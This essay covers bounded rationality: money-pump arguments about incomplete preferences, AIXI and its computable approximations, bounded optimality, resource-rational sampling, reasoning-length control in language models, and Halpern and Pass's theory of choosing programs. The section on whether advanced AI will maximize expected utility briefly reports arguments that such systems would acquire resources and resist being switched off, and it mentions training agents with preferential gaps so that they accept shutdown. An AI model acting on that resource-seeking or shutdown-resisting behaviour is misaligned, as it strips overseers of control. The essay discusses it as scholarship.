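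### What the rule costs a bounded robot

The rule requires the robot to remember the options it has rejected. It can forget any that is worse than another rejected option, because anything worse than the forgotten option is also worse than the other one. If each aim is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the robot never needs to remember more than 11 options with two aims, or 91 with three. A robot with a complete ranking doesn't need this list. If another robot takes over the afternoon's schedule, it also has to take over the list, or the trader can start again.

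Whether the robot also needs foresight depends on whether it can always keep its present plan. Suppose it can. It accepts any offer it prefers to that plan, refuses any offer worse than that plan or than something it has turned down, and tosses a coin in all other cases. Its plan is then never worse than anything it has turned down. These rules could conflict only over an offer that is better than the present plan but worse than some rejected option. By transitivity, the rejected option would then be better than the present plan, which never happens. The robot is therefore safe without knowing anything about future offers.

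Memory is not enough if options can vanish. Suppose the robot gives up A for B, the school closes early, and the robot can then choose only between nine hospital parcels and eight. Both are worse than A, so the rule forbids both. Thornley's proof that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences therefore assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. A robot that foresaw the closure would have kept A. But with thirty two-way choices ahead, there are more than a billion paths to consider. Thornley attributes any loss from lack of foresight to the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. This seems fair, because a robot that preferred B would have lost A in the same way.

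With a fixed exchange rate, the robot would only have to store one number instead of a list of rejected options. That is a practical reason to complete the ranking, and it may be a good one for a small machine. But it does not show that the gap in the ranking was a fault or help the robot choose the rate.

### Will advanced AI have to maximize expected utility?

The money pump matters in debates about AI because some writers use it to predict how advanced systems will behave. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a self-improving system will come to maximize expected utility, since otherwise it would be open to losing resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument, reasoning roughly that an agent we cannot represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, that sufficiently advanced systems will not do so, and that we will therefore be able to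 represent them as maximizing expected utility. Writers who accept this often add that such systems would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first step, though many writers had assumed that one did. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage contain nothing about exploitation. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that a policy (a rule for acting on observations) is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above zero, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so much of the case depends on the axiom that the robot violates.

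The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that all theorems have assumptions and that a short English summary will always omit some. He offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, a number specifies how much an agent would pay to move from one to the other. If no cycle of moves has a positive total price, then the agent's preferences are transitive in the sense that if it would pay to move from world A to B and from B to C, it would have to be paid to move from C to A.

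Shah's setup assumes completeness, as he acknowledged. Suppose the robot, which has no preference between A and B or between B and A-minus, has a price of 0 for each of those moves. It would pay something to get from A-minus back to A, so the prices around the cycle from A to B to A-minus to A add up to more than 0, and a trader can drain its account. But pricing both moves at 0 treats the robot as indifferent, which the small-improvement test has ruled out. Shah and Thornley agreed on most of the substance, including that one cannot argue that AI is dangerous from these theorems alone. They disagreed about whether leaving out completeness was a harmless abbreviation. Thornley has the stronger case here, because completeness is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

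The philosopher Adam Bales grants for the sake of argument that violating the axioms makes an agent exploitable, and asks whether advanced systems would avoid exploitation anyway. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. A weakness does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and can. Someone who wants to take advantage of a machine can also lie to it or use better knowledge of the stock market, and neither method requires a flaw in the machine's preferences.

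Avoiding exploitation also takes computation. Calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world is intractable, and Bales notes that this limits even a machine that only behaves *as if* it made the calculation, since its behaviour would amount to a solution of the same problem. He expects developers and competition to push systems some way toward expected utility, mostly in situations the systems often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. This prediction is much weaker than Omohundro's, and more plausible for any machine that has to economize on computation.

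Bales also doubts that the original prediction would be informative if it were true. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences look cyclic, but one can also say that it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. With enough freedom in choosing utilities, one can represent any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, accepts this but answers that the prediction becomes informative again if one decides in advance which resources to measure, such as money or energy, because an agent can waste those however one describes its wishes.

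### What the robot could gain by closing the gap

Wentworth and David Lorell give a different argument for completeness that does not need an exploiter. They think of an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change, and argue that the members would gain by making a bargain.

Suppose the robot's plan is (5, 5), and at noon the depot will toss a coin. On heads, the robot may give up one hospital parcel for three more school parcels, giving (4, 8). On tails, it may give up one school parcel for three more hospital parcels, giving (8, 4). It ranks neither result against (5, 5), so if it makes only changes that it prefers, it will stay at (5, 5) either way. But before the toss, accepting whichever swap comes up has expected scores of (6, 6), which are better for both the hospital and the school. By its own preferences, the robot should adopt that plan.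 It can follow the plan after the toss without acting against its preferences, because it does not prefer refusing the swap.

A robot that valued the two kinds of parcel equally would accept the same swaps. More generally, if the robot can randomize, any plan that is not worse than another available plan is a best plan for some weight. An observer who sees only one well-chosen plan can therefore always describe the robot as maximizing expected utility. This can fail if the robot cannot randomize. Suppose it can choose only among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and takes (4, 4). No weight makes that the best of the three, because one of the other two always has a weighted score of at least 5. If the robot could also toss a coin between those two, its expected scores would be (5, 5), and taking (4, 4) would be wasteful.

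Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to complete them. Petersen disputes Wentworth's claim that agents who keep their gaps must end up with dominated strategies. The coin example supports a more limited conclusion than Wentworth and Lorell's. The robot has to foresee the offers and assign them probabilities before it can tell that a bargain is worth making. Even then, the bargain only commits it to treating a school parcel as worth somewhere between a third of a hospital parcel and three hospital parcels. Every rate in that range leads to the same plan, and the range is still too wide to rank A against B. Further offers could narrow it, but a robot that meets only a few kinds of offer doesn't need an exact rate. Its builder may also have a reason to keep the gap. Thornley, for example, proposes training agents to have gaps so that they will let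 people shut them down.

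## Approximating an ideal agent or finding the best program: AIXI and bounded optimality

A builder who wants a machine to maximize expected utility can define the perfect agent, ignoring how much computation it would need, and then approximate it. Alternatively, the builder can start from the machine and look for the best program it can run. The best-known perfect agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

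### An agent for every computable world

Savage's theory lets the delivery robot start with any coherent probabilities. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter proposed specific starting probabilities, taken from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. He gave a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

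In each cycle, AIXI takes an action a and then receives an observation o and a reward r. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and print the observations and rewards. Suppose that in a 20-bit program the bridge is always open to traffic, and in a 23-bit program it rises at high tide. The first program starts with eight times the weight of the second, but AIXI discards it as soon as the robot meets a raised bridge.

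Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the whole agent in one line. At time t, looking m steps ahead, AIXI takes the action

aₜ* = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q).

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that prints exactly the observations and rewards in question when run on a universal machine U (a computer that can run any program) with the actions as input. This sum gives the weight of one possible future, given everything that has happened so far. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the world might do at each step and select the best reply.

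AIXI maximizes expected utility exactly, with reward as the utility. Veness and colleagues prove that if the shortest description of the true environment is K bits long, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most K × ln 2 over its entire life. For a 100-bit environment, the total is at most about 69, however many predictions AIXI makes. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) calls the theory parameter-free and argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

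No computer can run AIXI. Evaluating the last sum requires knowing which programs print the observed history. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and Turing's work implies that no method can identify all of them. A real computer could find more of the weight by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine how much was still missing. AIXI's hypotheses also cover only computable worlds. Since AIXI itself is not computable, they generally exclude a world that contains a second AIXI.

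Veness and colleagues therefore regard AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that ignores limits on computation. MacFie is more sceptical that such ideals can guide bounded reasoners. He points out that a theory of reasoning with limited resources has to trade quality against resource use, and concludes that an incomputable prior cannot be the correct trade-off.

### What the approximations compute

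Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits, runs each for at most t steps per cycle, and requires a proof that a program never overestimates the reward it will earn. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the programs that have such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl is superior, by his ordering of agents, to any other agent with the same limits on time and length.

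The comparison favours AIXItl because AIXItl uses about t × 2^l steps per cycle, while its rivals use only t. If programs are 100 bits long, roughly a dozen characters of text, and run for 1,000 steps per cycle, then on a machine that performs a billion steps a second, each rival needs a microsecond per decision and AIXItl needs about 40 quadrillion years, so only the rivals could meet a same-day deadline.

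Veness and colleagues gave up this kind of guarantee and built an agent that runs by approximating both planning and learning. Exact planning compares every sequence of actions and percepts, and with 4 actions and 16 percepts there are more than a billion sequences of five steps. Their agent instead samples possible futures, taking more samples of the actions that have done well so far. For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a set of small trees that predict the next bit from the last few bits. An efficient algorithm averages the predictions of all such trees up to a fixed depth, giving more weight to simpler trees.

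"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tests its agent on small games whose rules it had to learn from experience, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. In Pac-Man, the agent learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when chasing them is worthwhile. These results show that AIXI can inspire a working program, but they give little reason to think that the program is the best use of its computer, since the designers chose the trees and the number of samples using their own judgment, not the definition of AIXI.

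### A coherent agent that refuses to explore

The definition also leaves open the choice of universal machine U, which determines the programming language and hence the length of each program. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

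Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It starts with any computable policy, such as "always take the ring road", and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then define a world, "hell", that looks ordinary as long as the robot keeps to the ring road but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it tries anything else. They mix hell with AIXI's usual hypotheses, in the proportion 1 to ε, and show that the mixture is still a legitimate universal prior.

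1. The robot gives hell a probability of 1/1.1, or about 0.91.
2. While it keeps to the ring road, hell and the ordinary hypotheses predict the same observations, so its experience never changes that probability.
3. If it tried the bridge, it would expect at most the remaining 0.09 × 1 = 0.09.
4. The ring road is worth 0.8, so it takes the ring road again.

The robot would try the bridge only if its prospects on the ring road fell to about 0.1. Its predictions are excellent throughout, but AIXI's learning guarantee covers only the actions it takes, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the untried bridge. The bad machine doesn't have to be especially strange, because it can imitate the original with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 4 for ε = 0.1.

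A dogmatic AIXI will stick to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly and so earns an average of 1/3, even though guessing at random would earn 1/2. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct an *indifference prior* under which every policy is equally good. On a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, an AIXI with the wrong machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure itself uses a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum.

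One defence of AIXI was that no other policy dominates it over the computable environments. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is undominated over a class this large, so being undominated doesn't set AIXI apart. Whenever two policies differ, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after one policy's choice and 0 forever after the other's.

The dogmatic robot matters for the authority of the axioms because it violates none of them. It has a complete ranking and coherent probabilities, updates correctly, and maximizes expected utility. Anyone who criticizes it must appeal to something else, such as a restriction on reasonable starting beliefs or how well it delivers parcels.

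One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn alongside other agents, recommends Thompson sampling and notes that adding such a component can fix AIXI's failure to converge to optimal behaviour. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The dogmatic robot would act on an ordinary hypothesis about one time in eleven, try the bridge if that looked good, and discover that there was no hell.

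But by its own estimate, the robot would be taking a 91 percent risk of earning nothing forever. To learn well in the long run, it has to stop maximizing expected utility in the short run. Leike and Hutter also have reservations about this solution. One exploring agent they discuss has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the usual long-run standard by falling into a trap, because once it can't get out, every choice is optimal.

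AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, can also fail because it acts only on programs it has proofs about. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "Gödel prior" that stops it from taking any action.

### Counting the cost of thinking

More exploration would not make AIXI any faster. The second design strategy takes computation time into account from the start. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary expected utility maximization, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote his definition of type II: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." A chess player who follows Good's rule stops analysing a move when the likely improvement is no longer worth the time.

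In 1987, Horvitz applied the idea to computer systems that advise doctors. Besides taking time, an inference may lead to a recommendation whose reasons the doctor can't follow, so a slightly worse recommendation with a clear explanation can be more useful. Horvitz complained that computer scientists nearly always study how long an algorithm takes to finish. A system with an uncertain deadline needs an estimate of how good its answer will be if it has to stop early, so he favoured methods that produce a rough answer quickly and then refine it. Researchers now call these *anytime algorithms*.

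Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's rule into a calculation in the late 1980s. The *value of a computation* is the expected utility of the action the agent will take after it, allowing for the delay, minus the expected utility of the action it would take now. Suppose the robot currently values the bridge at 0.85 and the ring road at 0.82. It could run a traffic simulation that has a 0.2 chance of raising its estimate for the ring road to 0.94 and a 0.8 chance of lowering it to 0.79. If the estimate rises, the robot switches to the ring road and gains 0.09. If it falls, the robot takes the bridge anyway and gains nothing. Ignoring delay, the simulation is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. If each second of delay lowers utility by 0.01, the simulation is worth running if it takes one second but not if it takes two.

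A computation that cannot change the robot's choice has no value, however much the robot learns from it. Suppose a check on the bridge will move its estimate up or down by 0.02. The robot would still choose the bridge at 0.83, so the check has no value. But two independent checks might both lower the estimate, bringing it to 0.81. This has probability 0.25, and switching would then gain 0.01, so the pair is worth 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. A robot that evaluates one computation at a time, as Russell and Wefald's practical approximations did, would never start either check, even if both took almost no time.

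### Deciding how long to decide

The robot also needs time to work out whether the one-second simulation is worth running. If that takes half a second, the delay lowers expected utility by 0.005, which is most of the simulation's net value of 0.008. Deciding whether to make that estimate would take time too, which is the regress Savage feared. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem, so an agent that tried to follow Good's rule exactly could be worse off than one that ignored it.

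Engineers usually stop after one level and use a fixed rule there. Chess programs, for instance, have often looked a set number of moves ahead. Russell and Wefald proposed doing much of the work in advance, so that the program could estimate the value of a computation quickly while running. Such methods end the regress in practice, but there is no reason to think the fixed rule is the best one.

The economist Barton Lipman gave a theoretical answer in his 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*. He considered a hierarchy that, for the robot, would start with its routes, then add procedures for choosing a route, procedures for choosing a procedure, and so on. Lipman showed that under suitable conditions the hierarchy has a limit, a description of the robot's options that already takes every level into account, so adding another level would change nothing. An economist can then describe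 the robot as choosing optimally from those options, given what it can work out. This removes a logical objection to modelling bounded agents as optimizers. It is much less useful to the robot, which cannot write down an infinite hierarchy in the time it has to choose a route.

One can also keep the regress out of the model by having someone outside it evaluate the methods of reasoning. In his study of methods for guessing mathematical truths, MacFie assumes an analyst who can always work out how good each method is and what resources it uses. He admits that this assumption is false but thinks it worthwhile, because representing the analyst's own uncertainty would start a regress. Russell and Subramanian similarly leave the decision to the designer, who can think it through before the agent has to act.

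### The best program for a given machine

They call a program *bounded optimal* if no other program does better on the same machine in the environments for which it is intended. In symbols, it is

l_opt = arg max(l in L_M) Σ(E) p(E) × V(l, M, E).

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. The traditional ideal maximizes over all functions from observations to actions, including functions that no program could compute in time. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with tournament chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move in any position, but would lose every game on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (the number has about 20 million digits),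 so at least one must score best.

The utility function and probabilities in this definition are the designer's, and the program need not contain either. It might have preferential gaps, give incoherent odds or follow a few crude rules, and still be the best program for its machine. The axioms then apply to the comparison between programs, and a violation inside the program is a fault only if another program would avoid it and do better overall.

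Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to act before the next letter arrives, or the two will jam. It can run several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in sequence on each letter. When time is up, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

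Suppose a quick network takes 1 second and is right 40 percent of the time, and a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 80 percent of the time. A letter the machine fails to read scores 0. The table gives each program's score under three kinds of time pressure.

| Program | Deadline at exactly 5 seconds | No deadline, each second costs 0.05 | Deadline equally likely at any moment in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
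| Quick network only | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Slow network only | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that the pattern is general. With a known deadline, the best program is always the single most accurate network that finishes in time. When each second of delay reduces utility by a fixed amount, the best program is the single network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the loss from delay. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence can be better, because a quick network can supply an answer if the deadline arrives before a slower one finishes. They give an algorithm for finding the best sequence. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of networks, multiplied by the networks' total running time.

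In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network at the most profitable speed of six letters a minute, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The analysis also covers a designer who has to learn the networks and estimate their accuracy. If each learned network is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each accuracy estimate is within δ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ.

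Mail sorting is a convenient case because the letters do not depend on earlier decisions, the designer knows the distribution of arrival times, and programs are lists of ready-made parts. For chess, Russell and Subramanian could prove that a best program exists but could not identify it. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who will usually find it hard to solve. They add that no theory could specify the best way to use a given amount of computation on every problem. The designer has more time than the agent but is also finite, and has to search for programs with methods that may be no better than guesswork.

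Russell and Subramanian's own response was to ask for less. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if it would match every rival when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. More exactly, there must be numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is the machine M sped up k times, and V* is a program's worst score over environments of complexity n. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they call a sorting method optimal without caring whether someone could make it twice as fast.

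This weaker standard makes it possible to design a program without knowing the deadline. The combined program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. It matches a specialist that uses t seconds once it completes the first run with a budget of at least t. That budget is less than 2t, and all the earlier runs together take less time than that one, so the total is less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program therefore always has an answer at least as good as the specialist's. With that faster machine, it beat the specialist programs at every arrival rate in the mail-sorting simulation. A manufacturer with a thousand robots might still prefer to measure the arrival rate and use a specialist program rather than buy faster processors.

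### One sample or three

Psychologists have applied similar reasoning to people, in what Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call *resource-rational analysis*. They ask which strategy available to a mind with limited computation gives the best results once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Edward Vul and colleagues, in *One and Done?* (2014), used this approach to argue that people may often do well to decide from very few mental samples.

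In an illustration using the robot's junctions, the bridge is the better route at each one with some probability p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The robot cannot calculate p, but it can run rough simulations, in each of which the bridge turns out better with probability p. A robot that knew p would take the route more likely to be better and be right 75 percent of the time on average. If the robot follows a single simulation, it is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 66.7 percent. If it follows the majority of three, it is right 70 percent of the time on average.

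Two more simulations thus add only 3.3 percentage points to the chance of a correct choice. Whether they improve the robot's output depends on how long it needs to carry out its choice. If driving the route takes as long as 10 simulations, one simulation yields 60.6 correct choices per thousand units of time (0.667/11) and three yield 53.8 (0.70/13), so the robot that runs one simulation delivers more parcels. If driving takes as long as 100 simulations, the figures are 6.60 and 6.80, and three simulations are better. The two policies perform equally well when driving takes as long as 39 simulations.

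The robot that uses one simulation looks irrational by ordinary standards. At a junction where p is 0.7, it takes the worse bet 30 percent of the time, and it may choose differently when it meets the same junction again. Yet when the drives are short, correcting this behavior would reduce its total. Which program comes out best, however, depends on which strategies the analyst compares. A robot could skip the third simulation when the first two agree, which leaves the verdict unchanged and reduces the average number of simulations to 2.33. The break-even point then falls to about 26. An analyst who omits that strategy will call a program resource-rational when a better one was available.

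### Paying for information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed a more general account in the early 2010s, borrowing the mathematics of thermodynamics. Their agent begins with a default tendency p₀(x) to take each action x and ends with a tendency p(x). It chooses p to maximize

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and 1/β is the penalty for each unit of movement. The agent does best by taking each action with a probability proportional to p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)). So it chooses at random but favours actions with higher utility, and favours them more strongly as β rises and the information penalty shrinks.

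Suppose the bridge is worth 0.9, the ring road 0.8, and the robot takes each half the time by default. If β is 10, it should take the bridge with probability 0.73, which gives an expected utility of 0.873, or 0.862 after subtracting an information penalty of 0.011. Always taking the bridge would give 0.90 minus a penalty of 0.069, or about 0.831, which is worse than the 0.85 from tossing a coin. If β is 50, the robot should take the bridge more than 99 percent of the time, and as β grows without limit it becomes an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

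The formula makes precise how expected utility theory is the limiting case in which information carries no penalty, and it explains why a bounded agent might make small mistakes often and large ones rarely. But it does not measure computation. For a robot that bets on whether a number is odd, the penalty for moving from an even chance to certainty is ln 2, or about 0.69 units, whether the number is 12,345 or the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. A builder would have to set a different penalty for each problem, and choosing the right one requires knowing how hard the problem is.

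### How long should a reasoning model think?

Language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer have made these questions practical. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an AI agent continually decides how much computation, money and human attention to use in deciding what to do. Operating systems mostly impose limits and stop any process that exceeds them. Foster proposes budgets that the agent can reason about, so that it might devote more to a valuable goal or settle for a simpler method when the budget runs low. This is close to Good's rule and raises the same problem, since reasoning about the budget also uses resources.

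Researchers have also tried to control the length of the reasoning directly. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or, when it tried to finish, added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Extra reasoning raised its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 50 to 57 percent. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model to keep its reasoning to a length stated in the prompt by rewarding correct answers and penalizing deviations from that length. The user can then set the length, but still has to decide how much reasoning a question needs.

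A model's best reasoning length may be shorter than the time available allows. Aryo Gema and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Extra time cannot reduce accuracy in Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, because each network's accuracy is known and the machine keeps the answer from the most accurate one that has finished. A reasoning model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. To give it the mail sorter's guarantee, a builder would have to save its earlier answers and reliably identify the best one.

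## Choosing a program instead of an act: a prime-number bet and a medical choice

In bounded optimality, a designer chooses the agent's program. Expected utility theory can also treat the agent as choosing its own program, ranking programs as Savage's agent ranks acts. Researchers at Cornell University have developed two theories of this kind. In the first, the agent loses some utility for the computation its program performs. In the second, the agent describes its options as programs, and a theorem constructs the states of the world from the agent's preferences.

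### A bet on a prime number

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, begin with a bet on whether a given whole number is prime. The right answer wins $1,000, the wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. An agent that could compute without time or effort would never pass. Halpern and Pass expect many people without a computer to pass on all but simple numbers.

These stakes don't quite support the point. An agent that cares only about expected money should answer whenever it is more than 50.05 percent sure. Fewer than 4 percent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) are prime, so saying "not prime" without any calculation is worth about $925 on average for a random number in that range. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) uses better figures. The right answer about a random odd number wins only $2, the wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing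 still wins $1. The agent should now be about 99.9 percent sure before it answers, and a right answer earns only $1 more than passing. If the number is long enough, the computing costs more than that.

In their theory, the agent chooses a Turing machine M. Each machine has a complexity on each input, which can stand for its running time, its memory use, its length or the difficulty of finding it. The expected utility of M is

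EU(M) = Σ(s, t) Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)).

Here t is the input, s is a state of the world, and Pr(s, t) is the agent's joint probability for them. O(M, s, t) and C(M, s, t) are machine M's output and complexity on input t in state s. The agent picks the machine with the highest total, so this is still expected utility theory, with machines in place of acts.

The formal version of the bet uses numbers below 2⁴⁰ and a deadline of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. Complexity is 0 for a machine that meets the deadline and 10 for one that misses it. A right answer is worth 10 minus the complexity, so it is worth nothing if it comes late. A pass is worth 1 minus the complexity. Halpern and Pass leave the payoff for a wrong answer open. If it is −10 minus the complexity, in line with the original bet, an agent might face these options:

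| Program | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Pass at once | 1 |
| Careful test, never wrong, with a 2/3 chance of finishing in time | 6.7 |
| The same test, but pass just before the deadline if it has not finished | 7 |
| Quick test, always in time, right 90 percent of the time | 8 |

The quick test is best, although it is sometimes wrong. If it were right only 80 percent of the time, it would score 6, and the agent should run the careful test and pass when time runs short.

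### States in which a composite number is prime

In the table, the careful test has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. But whether a particular program finishes within 2²⁰ steps on a particular number is a mathematical question, like whether the number is prime, so a logically omniscient agent could only give it a probability of 0 or 1.

The theory therefore needs impossible states, as Hacking's proposal did for the digit of pi. Halpern, Pass and Seeman model these states in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2018) with a function Prime(s, t), which equals 1 if the number t counts as prime in state s. The function equals 1 for a composite number in some states, and a slow program finishes early in others.

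An agent that sees the number before choosing a program could simply pick whichever of "print *prime*" and "print *not prime*" is right, and the same trick works for the digit of pi. Making the agent choose before it sees the number would prevent this, but we would still need impossible states, because an agent that considered only consistent states would be certain how fast and how accurate every program is on every input.

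Like Garber's calculator, the theory doesn't constrain how uncertain the agent should be about mathematics. It allows a probability of 0.99 that 1,000 is prime. The lack of constraint matters more here because these probabilities determine which program the agent runs.

### What half a combination is worth

Decision analysts measure the *value of information* by how much it raises the expected utility of the agent's best choice. Halpern and Pass describe a case in which the usual calculation goes wrong. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Someone offers to reveal the first 20.

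The agent learns nothing about the secret from the offer, since each of the 1,000 numbers is as likely as before. The usual calculation therefore gives the offer no value. Yet the offer reduces the number of combinations to try from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁰, and people would clearly pay for that.

The calculation gives the right answer if the agent is choosing a program. Suppose the agent can try one combination per step and has 2²⁰ steps. Without help, it has one chance in 2²⁰ of opening the safe, a chance worth about 95 cents. With the 20 digits, it is certain to succeed. The *value of computational information* is the difference, just under $1,000,000. The first ten digits alone are worth about $976, and the next ten add about $999,000.

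Here the agent learns something from outside that makes its thinking more productive, such as a better algorithm, whereas the value of a computation in Russell and Wefald's sense concerns the agent's own further thinking. Halpern and Pass ask what it would be worth to learn a fast and perfect test for primes. If the number is drawn at random from those below 2⁴⁰, the test is worth little, because an agent without it can guess "not prime" and nearly always be right.

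If primes and non-primes are equally likely, they put the value close to 9, because they expect the best program the agent already has to earn little more than 1. That expectation is too low unless the non-primes are hard to recognize. More than half of the non-primes in the range are even, so a program that answers "not prime" to even numbers and passes on the rest would already earn about 3.3. An estimate of 9 would be reasonable if every non-prime were a product of two large primes.

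The same approach applies to conversations. Suppose an agent gains 100 units of utility if it correctly guesses a number between 1 and 100, and it can first ask seven yes-or-no questions. It can identify the number by halving the range with each question, so the conversation raises its expected utility from 1 to 100. Now suppose the agent is instead given the product of two large primes and told the number only if it finds the factors. An agent with unlimited computing power would still gain 99, but a bounded agent would gain almost nothing if factoring is as hard as most experts believe.

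### Biases that save effort

People tend to give early evidence more weight than late evidence, and Halpern and Pass derive this tendency from a model in which an agent loses a little utility for each signal it reads. The agent has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, and it receives a series of signals, each right with the same probability above one half. Once it is confident enough, it would lose more utility by reading another signal than it is likely to gain, so it guesses and ignores the rest.

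Suppose the delivery robot has a long list of reports on whether the bridge is open, each right 70 percent of the time. A correct guess scores 1 point, each report read subtracts 0.04, and the robot initially treats both answers as equally likely. Its best program stops reading as soon as one answer leads by two reports. The robot then reads 3.4 reports on average and is right 84 percent of the time, for a net score of 0.71. Waiting for a lead of three would raise its accuracy to 93 percent, but the extra reading would reduce its score to 0.67.

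If the list begins "open, open, closed, closed, closed, closed", the robot stops after two reports and concludes the bridge is open. If the same six reports come in reverse order, it concludes the bridge is closed. A robot that could read without using any resources would answer "closed" in both cases.

The rule can also lead two robots to opposite conclusions when they receive the same new reports. Suppose one has already seen a single report of "open" and the other a single report of "closed", and both then receive "open, closed, closed, closed". The first stops after one new report and concludes that the bridge is open. The second reads three and concludes that it is closed. Psychologists call this belief polarization.

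People also tend to stick with what they have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that those who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. Someone who is happy with a plan can reasonably decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the effort, while a newcomer has more to gain from it. In some cases, the bias was stronger when there were more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can reproduce this too, by assuming that beginning the analysis lowers a person's utility, and lowers it more when there are more alternatives.

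That assumption shows how flexible the theory is. A modeller who chooses the complexity function after seeing the behaviour can make many habits look optimal. The derivations show that these biases could save enough effort to be worthwhile, but someone would have to measure the effort of reading a report or comparing a plan, independently of the behaviour, to show that they do. Halpern and colleagues call for work on how best to model this effort and suggest that experiments could test the choice of complexity function.

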